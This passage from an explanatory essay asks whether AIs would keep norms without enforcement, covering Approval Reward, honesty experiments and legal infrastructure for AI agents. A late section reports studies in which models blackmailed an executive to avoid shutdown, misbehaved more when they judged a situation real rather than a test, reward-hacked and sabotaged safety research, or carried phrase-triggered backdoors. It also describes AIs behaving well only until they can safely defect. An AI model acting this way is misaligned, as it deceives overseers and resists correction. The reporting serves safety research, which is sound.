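These programs can hold each other to cooperation in a single round, without reputation or later punishment, because each one's choice depends on the other's. Humans who release any AI that sounds sincere are more like the program that always cooperates, because their choice does not depend on what the AI will really do. FairBot would still cooperate with them, but PrudentBot would take advantage of them.

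The result is a theorem about small programs whose code is fully visible. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect real AIs to run on proofs, and use proof as a stand-in for other ways of reasoning about a mind. Today's AI systems consist of enormous numbers of learned numerical parameters that nobody can interpret in detail, and another AI might find them just as hard to interpret. The theorem therefore shows that agents that can understand one another's workings could cooperate without outside enforcement, but not that superintelligences would have this ability.

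Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest a more practical method for AIs that distrust each other. Two superintelligences could supervise the construction of a third, then gradually hand power over to it until it could carry out their agreement. Each would still have to understand the third AI well enough to trust it, which is why humans could not simply join in.

### Treaties with Native Americans

Yudkowsky and Soares cite treaties between Native Americans and European colonists as historical evidence. Europeans broke some of these agreements once the tribes could no longer resist, and forced them off land that the treaties covered. The Europeans saw themselves as being in the last round of a repeated game, with no future cooperation to lose. They had little reputation to protect, since other countries did not fully trust them anyway, and they suffered little for betraying people they regarded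 as foreign. They may also have felt no guilt.

Another case comes from India, where the East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, a military commander, become ruler of Bengal. Not long afterwards, the company effectively ruled Bengal itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares add in a note that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, and that some of the tribes concerned still exist. They also accept that many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously. So the cases do not show that the strong always betray the weak. Finding out how often they do would require comparing the treaties Europeans kept with those they broke, and working out how far the balance of power explains the difference. The colonists' desire for land gave them more to gain from breaking a treaty, while the tribes' weakness made breaking it less risky. Colonists who kept a treaty may have felt bound by it, or may simply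 not have wanted what the tribe had.

The broken treaties count against relying on honour alone. Colonists broke them even though humans have evolved a sense of honour and many of the colonists came from societies that prized it. The colonists were also far closer in ability to the people they betrayed than humans would be to a superintelligence. The kept treaties are harder to apply to AI, because if feelings of obligation explain why they were kept, they offer reassurance only about agents that have such feelings.

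Yudkowsky and Soares still object to humans cheating AIs first, even when a user promises a chatbot a $2,000 tip for a better answer and never intends to pay.

### Humans in the place of orangutans

Believers in voluntary exchange could reply that the colonists used force, and that a peaceful order would give strong agents better ways to get what they want. A critic of Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024), which contains the Foresight Institute chapter, pointed out that voluntary cooperation has been very good for humans but not for orangutans, because orangutans are poor at taking part in human society. The critic fears that humans would be in the same position in a society of superintelligent AIs.

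The comparison is meant to rebut the idea that everyone has something to trade. Orangutans are better than people at some things, such as moving through the forest canopy, but hardly anyone has a reason to hire them. In chess, human-computer teams are no longer the best players, because the human has nothing useful to add. The lawyer who pays a slower accountant gains only if dealing with the accountant costs her less than the time she saves is worth. If explaining the job and checking the work take her longer than doing the job herself, she has no reason to hire the accountant.

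The critic also doubts that voluntary trades with a superintelligence would be good for the humans who accepted them. People make predictable mistakes, and a much cleverer trading partner could offer them deals they would accept and later regret. Someone would have to work out which deals were good for people, and that is a large part of the problem of giving AIs the right values. Voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid that problem.

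Barnett's answer about wild animals, that humans can make agreements and they cannot, also applies to orangutans. The Foresight Institute chapter attributes the cruel treatment of animals to the lack of any framework for voluntary dealings between species, and argues that humans have a chance to set one up before AIs outgrow them. That would help only if the AIs did not later agree on rules that excluded humans. The orangutan comparison shows that being able to do useful work is not enough if the stronger party can get it done more cheaply, though how soon AIs could do without human work is a separate question.

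### Rivals who might need human allies

The main reply to this view is that humans may never face a superior agent alone. There might be several strong AIs with different goals, and one that feared another would have a reason to seek human help. Hobbes's weak man could kill a strong one by joining with others, and the women in Hume's example found allies among the men. An AI might keep its promises to humans because it needed their help against its rivals, or because other AIs would punish it if it did not.

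Pessimists answer that rival AIs could make peace and divide up what humans have. Some critics expect an AI that wanted only paperclips and another that wanted only pencils to be mortal enemies, because they could not both fill the universe with their favourite object. But each would prefer half the universe to being shut down by humans or losing everything in a war with the other.

A simple example shows how much help humans would need to offer one AI to turn it against another. Suppose two equally strong AIs could split resources worth 100 and leave humans nothing, so that each gets 50. War would destroy 20 and leave the winner 80. If humans help the first AI and ask for nothing in return, it should choose war only if their help raises its chance of winning from 50% to more than 62.5%, because 0.625 × 80 is 50. If they ask for 10 of the winnings, it needs a chance of more than about 71%.

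Distrust between the AIs would make human help more attractive. If the first AI thought there was a 20% chance that its rival would break the agreement and take everything, the split would be worth only 40 to it. It would then accept the humans' offer, including the payment of 10, if their help gave it a chance above 57%. AIs that could verify each other's promises, as FairBots can, would not have this distrust, so humans would have to offer much more.

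## The view that norms hold because most people want to keep them

An agent that needs nobody and that nobody can punish keeps a norm only if guilt or a similar motive outweighs what it would gain by breaking it. Steven Byrnes disputes Barnett's account of why people rarely cheat, and thinks this kind of motive is also the main reason people keep norms in ordinary human societies. In his view, police, courts and gossip work because only a small minority don't care about norms, and because most of the people who do the policing do care.

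### Why checks need honest people

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes imagines designing a society on the assumption that everyone is a potential thief. A homeowner buys a burglar alarm, but the installer might be a burglar. The company has a good reputation, but the people who vouch for it might be in on the scheme. The same worry applies to whoever counts the votes, guards the weapons or writes the software that collects taxes. Some cryptocurrency projects try to run on rules that need no trust, and Byrnes thinks they have achieved little outside their own networks. Polymarket, a betting site of this kind, works well except when somebody has to decide what happened in the real world.

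He argues that real institutions survive because up to about 99% of people will take up whatever norm prevails and spend their own resources on rooting out the 1% who undermine it. Suppose a fraud case has to pass through a detective, a prosecutor and a judge, and one corrupt official is enough to bury it. If 99% of officials are honest by conviction, about 97% of cases get through, compared with about one in a million if only 1% are. The second figure is too low, since calculating officials would also do their jobs when they were likely to be caught taking bribes, but then someone would have to monitor the people responsible for catching them.

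The same proportions matter for peer punishment. In the earlier public goods example, it took punishment from two of the five contributors to deter a free rider. If each contributor has a 99% chance of being someone who punishes out of conviction, the group almost always includes at least two such people, compared with about once in a thousand times if the chance is 1%.

Byrnes supports his claim with the record of nation-building. Giving a good constitution to a corrupt society with little trust does not turn it into Switzerland, so laws must depend on something else. That is true, but bribery can also persist because it pays when everyone else takes bribes, which requires no special motive. His other example is a former boss he considers a sociopath, who rose to head of research at a major American university. This case shows that checks can fail, but a single career is not enough to estimate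 how often they do.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes treats the brain as a system that learns from reward signals, much as some AI systems do. Evolution has fixed what triggers these signals, so that pain feels bad and food feels good when we are hungry. One trigger is how other people feel about us. We feel good when a friend we are talking to seems pleased with us, and bad when she seems displeased. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward. He thinks that imagining what an absent friend would think also triggers it, probably thousands of times a day.

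In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses a spider to explain why the signal continues when the friend is absent. Knowing that there is a big spider somewhere behind the sofa is unpleasant even though it is out of view. Byrnes proposes that part of the brain learns which thoughts resemble seeing a spider and sets off the real signal for those as well. If the bad feeling came only when the spider was in view, a person could stop it by closing their eyes, and would soon learn to do that. Instead, the feeling keeps coming, and the person never learns that an unseen spider is harmless. By the same process, a thought that resembles being caught by a friend hurts even when she cannot find out.

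Approval Reward differs from a reward given only when someone sees good behaviour. Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rule, which is compatible with cheating and lying whenever nobody is looking. In the deterrence condition, a reward like the button's depends on p, the chance of discovery, whereas Approval Reward adds to m.

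Suppose a robot gains 3 by breaking a rule and 10 if someone sees it comply. If there is a 50% chance that someone is watching, it expects 5 from complying, so it complies. If the chance falls to 20%, it expects only 2, so it breaks the rule. A person whose imagination makes breaking the rule feel as bad as losing 4 complies in both cases.

Approval Reward also affects what people want to want. Someone can dislike homework, for example, and wish they enjoyed it. Byrnes thinks such wishes come mostly from imagining which desires would impress the people we admire. He expects that an agent without Approval Reward would want to keep its goals, because keeping them is the best way to achieve them. It would see a norm as an obstacle, while most people see at least some norms as part of who they are.

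The drive does not favour any particular norm, which makes it less reassuring than it sounds. Byrnes says that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. A person who changes friends may take on new norms and feel just as proud of them. One reader of Byrnes's essay said he replaced the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional character he chose, and then began to feel proud of selfish acts. This is a single unverified report, but it illustrates how someone could lose a norm while still having the drive.

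Another reader objected that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms but not why anyone first punished a violation, because punishing a liar impresses onlookers only if they already see the punishment as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied with an example of two sisters, one of whom wants pizza and the other sushi, when their parents will buy only one. Each makes the other's evening worse, and they get angry without any norm being involved. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at what they dislike, so getting angry at a liar becomes a way to impress a friend who values honesty. Byrnes admits he has not worked out how the initial anger arises.

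Nobody has yet found the small groups of brain cells that he thinks produce these feelings. The weaker claim that humans have some evolved capacities for norms has broader support. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a growing case that people have psychological mechanisms that help them learn the rules around them, follow those rules and punish others who don't. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* adds that people find many norms deeply meaningful. Both claims could be true even if imagined approval isn't the source of all of this.

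### How a motive that costs its owner could evolve

A person who keeps a norm when nobody would find out gives up what they could have gained by breaking it. Byrnes suggests that evolution produced such people because humans are poor planners. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves, even though they know injuries are bad for them. Similarly, people who had to work out each time that a good reputation would be useful would often not bother. Wanting approval for its own sake avoids this problem, though it sometimes makes people honest when they gain nothing from it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain honour in much the same way, and Byrnes agrees with them that a very capable planner would not need this shortcut.

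In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norm Internalization* (2017), Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson tested whether such a motive could spread. They simulated groups whose members decide whether to join in a collective effort and whether to punish those who don't. Each member weighs the material payoff against the value of following the norm, and inherits a number, set to zero at the start of the simulation, that determines how much the norm counts.

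In a wide range of simulations, people's attachment to the norm rose until they cooperated without a material reason. It rose much more easily when the norm required members to punish free riders than when it required them only to contribute. Most simulated people ended up with a moderate attachment. In some runs, a few would sacrifice almost anything for the group, and a few ignored norms altogether. This resembles the mixed population that Byrnes describes, but the model starts with people who can already punish one another. It shows how enforcement could produce a conscience, but not whether one would develop in an agent that others had never been able to punish.

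The economist Robert Frank gives another reason in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argues that emotions such as guilt can benefit the people who have them if others can recognise those emotions. Suppose a business owner needs a manager for a distant branch, where she would never find out about theft. The job is worth 50 more to the manager than any other, and a thief could take another 80. If the owner cannot tell candidates apart, a thief who gets the job ends up with 130 and an honest manager with 50. If she recognises and rejects thieves with probability r, a thief's expected gain falls to (1 − r) × 130, which is less than the honest manager's 50 once r is above about 62%.

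In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise cheats. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, then played a single Prisoner's Dilemma in secret and predicted what their partners would do. About a quarter of all choices were defections, but when a player predicted that a partner would defect, the partner did so more than half the time. The predictions were better than chance but far from reliable. Frank's mechanism also depends on emotions that are hard to fake, and an AI's emotions may not be hard to fake.

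### Barnett's reply

Barnett holds that people came to care about norms because norms benefited them, and that AIs would do the same. Byrnes agrees that culture supplies the norms, but he thinks the readiness to adopt them and feel proud of it is innate, so showing that a particular norm is learned does not refute him. They disagree about how a learner without this readiness would behave. Byrnes expects it to learn what other people punish as it would learn any other fact, and to keep looking for a way around the rule.

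Byrnes also doubts that honest people have done the calculation Barnett attributes to them. He says he doesn't consider theft or murder at all, let alone weigh the risks. If someone studied how to get away with theft for months, as seriously as people study economics, Byrnes suspects they would find opportunities with almost no risk of getting caught. Prisons hold many people who did try, but he thinks sociopaths are often impulsive and bored by details. A highly capable agent might share their indifference but not their impulsiveness or boredom with details.

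Byrnes also questions Barnett's paperclip example, arguing that an AI that owned property might make even more paperclips if it also released a deadly virus. Barnett answers that a pandemic would cause a recession and leave survivors who wanted revenge, and that humans too weak to take revenge would not be worth attacking. Byrnes replies that the AIs might still agree among themselves to kill humans and take their property. Barnett has to show that this would not benefit the AIs, whereas a conscience would rule it out in advance.

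Barnett's argument is strongest on how quickly norms can change. Students who hand in essays written by ChatGPT presumably have ordinary consciences, and many started to cheat once it was easy. Byrnes could reply that students care about the approval of their classmates, who were cheating too. That may well be right, but then the drive for approval protects whatever norm is popular, and a large enough change in incentives can change which norm is popular.

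Byrnes better explains why some people keep norms when nobody is watching, including officials who could safely take bribes. If people considered only what they stood to gain or lose, we should expect them to cheat whenever they were confident of getting away with it, and to cheat more when the gain was larger.

### What people do when nobody is watching

Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal and colleagues tested this in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), a field experiment with 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant went to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, theatre or similar place, told an employee that he had found a wallet outside, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Most also contained a key. Some held no money and others held the equivalent of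 about $13. The researchers then waited to see which employees would email the owner.

On average, 40% of employees wrote to the owner when the wallet had no money, and 51% did when it had some. The return rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum.

| Money in the wallet | Share of employees who contacted the owner |
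|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| About $13 | 61% |
| About $94 | 72% |

The gain from keeping the wallet, g in the deterrence condition, rose from almost nothing to $94, yet more people gave it up. Neither the professional economists nor the members of the public surveyed had predicted this. Either the expected penalty rose as well or people felt worse about keeping the money. The researchers found no sign that cameras or colleagues explained the result. Respondents to a separate survey said that keeping a wallet with more money would feel more like stealing. Concern for the owner also played a part, since employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to write if the wallet contained a key, which is valuable only to its owner.

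The experiment is good evidence that many people have an internalised norm against theft, but it does not show that nearly everyone does. More than a quarter of employees did not report the wallet with $94, though some may have been busy or forgetful. Reporting rates also differed widely between countries, with most employees in Switzerland writing to the owner and fewer than a quarter doing so in China. But when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China for *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement* (2023), they found that many employees who sent no email had kept the wallet safe in case the owner came back. The original experiment had counted such employees as dishonest.

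Another way to test the role of observers is to make people feel watched when they are not. Early experiments suggested that a picture of eyes was enough to make people more generous. In *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity*, Stefanie Northover, William Pedersen and colleagues (2017) combined the available evidence from 26 experiments on how much people gave (2,732 participants) and 27 on whether people gave at all (19,512 participants). They found no reliable effect on either.

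*Do 'Watching Eyes' Influence Antisocial Behavior?* (Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox, 2019) found a different result for bad behaviour. It combined 15 experiments with a total of 2,035 participants, and pictures of eyes reduced the risk of acts such as littering and stealing by 35%. People may respond differently because stealing breaks a clear rule, whereas giving to a stranger is usually optional. Some of the bad behaviour may also have moved elsewhere. In *'Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You'* (2012), Daniel Nettle, Kenneth Nolan and Melissa Bateson report that thefts fell by 62% at the university bicycle racks where they put up pictures of eyes and rose by 65% at the other racks.

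These studies do little to settle the dispute. Eyes on a poster might remind honest people of what others would think, as Approval Reward predicts, or make thieves worry about cameras, as Barnett would expect. The posters' failure to increase generosity also fits both views, because people who constantly imagine an audience don't need a reminder, and people who calculate know that a poster can't see them. The thieves who moved to another rack do seem to have been calculating.

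### People who lack the motive

Byrnes explains sociopathy as a very weak or absent Approval Reward, along with little sympathy. Researchers mostly study the closely related trait of psychopathy, which combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive behaviour. His figure of 1% roughly matches the strictest measurements. Ana Sanz-García, Clara Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined earlier surveys and put the share at 4.5% overall, but at 1.2% in studies that used the standard clinical checklist. Since psychopathy is a matter of degree, both numbers depend on the cutoff researchers choose.

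If Byrnes is right, people high in psychopathy should keep norms only when it benefits them. Matthew Gervais, Michelle Kline and colleagues (2013) found something close to this in *The Strategy of Psychopathy*. They had strangers talk and then, without warning, play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Callous and manipulative participants defected selectively, and were more likely to do so against a partner who had kept interrupting them or one with whom they had found no sign of a shared future, such as common friends or interests.

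This may partly support Barnett's view, because the prospect of a useful relationship seems to restrain even people with little conscience. But it restrained them only towards partners who might be useful later. A highly capable agent with the same character would treat people well while it needed them and stop when it didn't, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares predict for superintelligence. The participants were students with relatively high scores on a questionnaire rather than diagnosed psychopaths, so the study is better evidence about psychopathic tendencies than about the 1%.

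### Empathy and whom it leaves out

Byrnes distinguishes the wish for approval from sympathy, which makes another person's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. In *Social drives 1*, he traces both to the same hypothetical brain circuit and argues that the circuit's effect reverses when we see someone as an enemy.

| How I see the other person | When they are thinking about me | When they are not |
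|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone I admire | I want them to approve of me | I want them to be happy |
| Enemy | I want to provoke them | I enjoy their suffering |

*Neural Responses to Ingroup and Outgroup Members' Suffering Predict Individual Differences in Costly Helping* (2010), by Grit Hein, Giorgia Silani and colleagues, describes an experiment with football supporters that is consistent with this view. Fans watched other people receive painful electric shocks and could spare them half the pain by taking it themselves. They did this more often for a supporter of their own club than for a rival supporter. In some participants, a brain region associated with reward became more active when a rival was in pain, and these people helped rivals less. Only a small number of men took part, but they had no material reason to treat the two groups differently.

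Sympathy can also fail without any hostility. Byrnes points out that because seeing another person suffer is unpleasant, people can feel better by helping, by looking away, or by convincing themselves that the sufferer is doing fine or doesn't matter. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed something similar with money in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or they could each get $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

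In another version, participants did not know at first which choice was better for the stranger, but could click a button to find out for free. Nearly half did not click, and most of those took the $6. Many people evidently wanted to avoid feeling selfish more than they wanted the stranger to have the money. This weakens the reassuring interpretation of the wallets, because the employees could see what they would be taking and from whom, whereas a powerful agent whose actions affect millions could easily avoid learning about the harm.

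An AI with human-like social motives might not treat humans well. Byrnes thinks people feel less sympathy for those they regard as unimportant and care most about the approval of those they look up to. If a highly capable AI looked up to other AIs, it might keep their norms and ignore ours, much as teenagers ignore the middle-aged. The colonists who broke treaties with Native Americans had ordinary human motives and cared what other colonists thought of them.

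Strong sympathy without any respect for what people want would also be dangerous. Byrnes notes that it would motivate us to slip drugs into unhappy people's drinks to cheer them up. He thinks the wish for approval usually stops us, since the person we were helping would object. An AI would need both motives in the right balance, and he doesn't know what that balance is.

### Three kinds of future AI

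Whether an AI would have anything like Approval Reward depends on how people build it, and Byrnes considers three cases. One is large language models, which learn mainly by imitating human writing. Since humans care about approval, these models behave to some extent as though they did too. Optimists find this encouraging, while pessimists call the behaviour fake or fragile and expect it to break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, and he doesn't expect language models to lead to AI with the full range of human abilities, though many researchers disagree.

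He expects such AI to learn mainly from rewards instead. It would then have no Approval Reward unless programmers built it in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. Researchers normally use reward functions that respond to what an AI does, like the robot's button. Approval Reward responds to what a person is thinking, so programmers would have to identify the right thoughts inside the AI. The same drive might also have different effects in an AI, because it would not grow up with a human body among human children.

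Theorists also study an ideal maximiser, an agent that ranks possible outcomes and always takes the action with the best expected result. Byrnes sees no way to fit Approval Reward into this framework under the usual assumptions, because the maximiser cares about how the world turns out, while pride depends on what kind of agent one is. He expects 0% of maximisers, and 0% of AIs that learn from rewards, to want to follow norms for their own sake. He then objects to using the word "norm" at all, since the only rules left would be those that hold even when the enforcers are looking for ways to cheat.

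A reader of the essay objected that companies would not sell such ruthless systems, because customers want products that are safe and easy to steer. Byrnes answered that a capable AI would behave well until it could safely stop, just as people who plan a coup don't announce it. He added that researchers built MuZero, a system that taught itself to play board games, with no obvious prospect of profit. Commercial pressure favours AI that seems trustworthy, and how far it favours AI that actually is depends on how well customers can tell the difference.

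In 2026, Byrnes revisited whether Approval Reward would survive a large difference in power, and argued both sides. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. An AI that could lie with no chance of discovery might stop imagining being caught, or might brainwash people into admiring it. But Byrnes is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right, so approval cannot be all he wants. He concludes that pride in one's own honesty could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions, which he is still trying to work out.

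### Whether trained models hold norms or display them

Some of this can be tested on language models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. In one version, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

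One would expect that pattern from an agent that behaves well for an audience, but it is not proof, because the model's belief was not randomly assigned. Something else about a response, such as how closely the model had read the emails, might have affected both its conclusion and its choice.

Training can make misconduct much rarer. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught OpenAI's model o3 to reason about a set of rules against deceiving people. In their tests, the rate at which it secretly withheld or distorted information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced misconduct, so some of the improvement may come from the model recognizing tests more often.

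Good conduct may also fail to carry over from one kind of task to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The cheating led to wider misconduct, including attempts to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

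In *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2026) showed how well a model can hide such a gap. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers trained another version to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase. This version became hostile when the phrase was present but otherwise seemed normal, so someone who didn't know the phrase could have asked it thousands of questions and found nothing wrong.

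Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that an AI holds a norm when an AI that only displays norms would pass the same tests. If both kinds of AI behave well 99% of the time, another good answer does not change the odds of which kind is being tested. Bad behaviour is more informative, since it shows that the norm was not strong enough in at least one situation. The wallet experiment could reveal more about people because the employees did not know they were in a study. Researchers have trouble arranging this for models that often recognise a test.

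Researchers can also look inside the model. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reports that misconduct increased in some evaluations when it suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent being tested. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the evaluations. But the intervention may also have disturbed other things, and nobody has yet found an internal measurement that distinguishes wanting to keep a norm from knowing that someone is checking.

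## The view that the mechanisms can be rebuilt for AI agents

Some legal scholars and AI researchers want to build institutions that make good conduct advantageous for AI agents whatever their motives, so that the institutions would work even if nobody could tell whether an agent accepts a norm or only appears to. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out plans in the world, such as buying goods or running a website.) They accept that reputation and punishment will not work on such agents on their own, but think people can supply what is missing.

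The main thing AI agents lack is a lasting identity. A person has one face and a set of acquaintances who take years to replace, so a bad reputation is hard to escape. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call such obstacles "identity friction" and point out that AI agents face almost none. A sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted firm sometimes close it and open another. The sanction, s, and the lost cooperation, L, in the deterrence condition would then fall on an identity the agent no longer uses.

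### A name that lasts

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training an AI to behave well with training drivers, and compares its own technical proposals with traffic lights and speed cameras, which work on whoever is driving. One proposal is to link an agent to a verified person or company, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. Another is to give each running copy of an AI system its own ID, because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. The ID could also connect an agent to any helpers it creates, so that the agent could not hide a harmful job by dividing it among them.

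In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) wants AI agents to be registered, as companies are. Anyone who wants to sue needs a defendant and an address for the legal papers. Companies have to register both, so a cheated customer doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield also wants the law to penalise businesses that deal with an agent without checking its registration, just as it already penalises employers who fail to check that a recruit may legally work.

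Revoking the registration would then cut off the agent's income from customers who check registrations. The fewer customers who check, the less the agent loses. If those who check account for only 30% of its future business, it keeps the other 70%. Checking takes effort, so many customers would leave it to others unless they were penalized for not checking.

An agent's ID can keep its owner hidden from most parties. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design in which a registry records who owns each agent and issues the agent a pseudonym. Trading partners see only the pseudonym unless they have grounds to ask for more. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that China has built a national system that hides the owner from every business and discloses it only to a legally authorised body. Companies that sell identity software, by contrast, tend to treat "no anonymous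 agents" as a basic requirement.

### Something to lose

An agent with a lasting name also needs something others can take away. Leibo and colleagues borrow an idea from Roman law, under which a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. AI agents could similarly be required to put money in escrow or hold insurance before they trade.

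The deterrence condition shows how large the deposit has to be. If an agent feels no guilt and is willing to abandon its identity, the deposit D is all it can lose, and the condition becomes

D ≥ g/p

A deposit of 20 is enough to deter a theft that brings 10 and has an even chance of discovery. A more capable agent may be able to steal 100 and cut the chance of discovery to 10%, which raises the required deposit to 1,000. Few honest newcomers could afford that. A deposit that deters may also be too small to compensate the victim. If an agent would gain 10 by wrecking a database worth 5,000, a deposit of 20 is enough to deter it, but if it goes ahead anyway, the victim still loses 4,980 after receiving the deposit.

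Sanctioned agents could also lose access to the models they run on. Many agents depend on large models from a few companies, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that these companies could refuse them service after a sanction. An agent that runs a freely downloadable model on its own hardware would escape this penalty. In *Agents, Inc*, Kevin Werbach proposes several levels of registration, with limited liability as an incentive for owners to register voluntarily. Courts could still reach an owner's other assets as a backstop.

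Finally, others have to be able to learn what an agent has done. Chan and colleagues propose a system through which agents and people could report incidents, including those caused by agents that no company monitors. It would need a way to filter out false reports, which capable agents could write convincingly and in bulk. Records may also stay on one company's platform. A restaurant can't move its Yelp reviews to Google, and an AI company might prefer to keep its reputation system closed to rivals' agents.

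### One purchase from start to finish

No technical standard yet covers every step from giving an agent authority to holding someone responsible, according to *AI Identity* (2026). The following example shows how several of the proposals might work together.

A shop's agent wants to buy lamps for $10,000 from a wholesaler's agent. The wholesaler has registered its agent and left a deposit of $15,000. The registry has verified the wholesaler, issued a pseudonym, and stored a profile that lists the model the agent runs on and the sales it is authorized to make. The shop's agent asks the registry whether the pseudonym is valid and whether the seller may make a sale of this size. Both answers are yes, so it pays. It might skip these checks for a $10 purchase.

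The lamps never arrive. The shop's agent files a complaint that includes the seller's pseudonym, the contract and a log of the messages. A court decides there is a case to answer and orders the registry to reveal the wholesaler, which gets a chance to defend itself. The court finds that the selling agent knew the lamps did not exist when it sold them. It takes $15,000 from the deposit to refund the shop $10,000 and collect a $5,000 fine. The registry suspends the selling agent and publishes the finding, and other agents stop dealing with it.

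Suppose the lost trade is worth $20,000 and courts reach the right finding in 80% of such cases. The fraud brings in $10,000, and its expected cost is 0.8 × $35,000, or $28,000. If the agent can return under an unconnected name, it keeps its trade and the expected cost falls to 0.8 × $15,000, or $12,000, which is still slightly more than the fraud brings in. If courts also reach the right finding only 60% of the time, the expected cost falls to $9,000 and the fraud is profitable.

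### Agents whose owners cannot answer for them

The penalty in this example falls on the wholesaler, which helps only if the wholesaler can control its agent. *How to Count AIs* uses the term "thin identity" for a link between an AI's action and a responsible human, and argues that the law also needs a "thick" identity for the AI itself. The reason is that an AI may pursue goals its user never intended. If the law could make those goals harder to reach, it could influence the AI directly, but only if it had the right one. In the words of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), "Punishing Claude to deter Qwen would do no good." (The two are models from different companies.)

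Some agents may have no owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. When it causes harm, there is nobody to sue. They find a precedent in maritime law. Because shipowners may be abroad or hide behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself, without anyone having to believe it is conscious, and sell it if nobody pays the claim.

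Leibo and colleagues would treat some AIs in the same way. They define personhood as an "addressable bundle" of obligations, including those the AI owes to others and any that others owe to it. "Addressable" means others can find the AI and hold it to its duties. Societies can choose what goes into the bundle, so an AI could own money that a court can seize but have no right to vote. Salib and Goldstein also give the ability to seize an AI's money as one reason to let it own property.

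Copying makes any such status hard to apply. If an agent commits fraud and then splits into three, a court has to decide whether to punish one copy or all of them. Hadfield and colleagues want registries to track each agent's ancestry. Leibo and colleagues also consider a scheme in which an agent can trade only if a supervisor and other agents vouch for it. If it cheats, they suffer too, and its copies inherit its bad record. This would make it harder for an agent to escape its record, but it would also give the group a reason to hide its members' cheating.

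Lawmakers have begun to consider AI personhood. Argentina's Congress is debating a bill that would allow companies that humans own but only AI agents run, and Delaware has introduced a similar proposal. Hadfield and colleagues are not convinced that such companies are needed for accountability, because the law already covers negligence and corporate wrongdoing. They also worry that owners could use an AI with its own legal status to avoid paying for harm, especially if the AI has little money of its own.

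### How sanctions teach

Penalties can teach an agent what is appropriate as well as change its calculations. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that people learn what is appropriate from sanctions, which they define as any words or acts that convey approval or disapproval, including a glare.

On this view, a person's decisions can be modelled on the way a language model continues a text. Someone who walks into a café does what fits the pattern of similar occasions, including one when somebody was told off for jumping the queue. After enough practice, people join the queue without thinking. What is appropriate also depends on the setting, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for one that handles complaints.

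On this account, people and AIs do not need to share goals. Leibo and colleagues think societies survive deep disagreement because they have ways to resolve conflicts, and would rather fit AIs into those arrangements than search for one correct set of values. Byrnes's robot is the obvious difficulty, since it learned from rewards to follow the rule only when somebody was watching. Leibo and colleagues were more hopeful in 2024 because the leading AI systems had learned mainly by imitating people. Developers have since relied more on rewards, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that one model learned from rewards to cheat on programming tasks.

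### Practice on rules that do not matter

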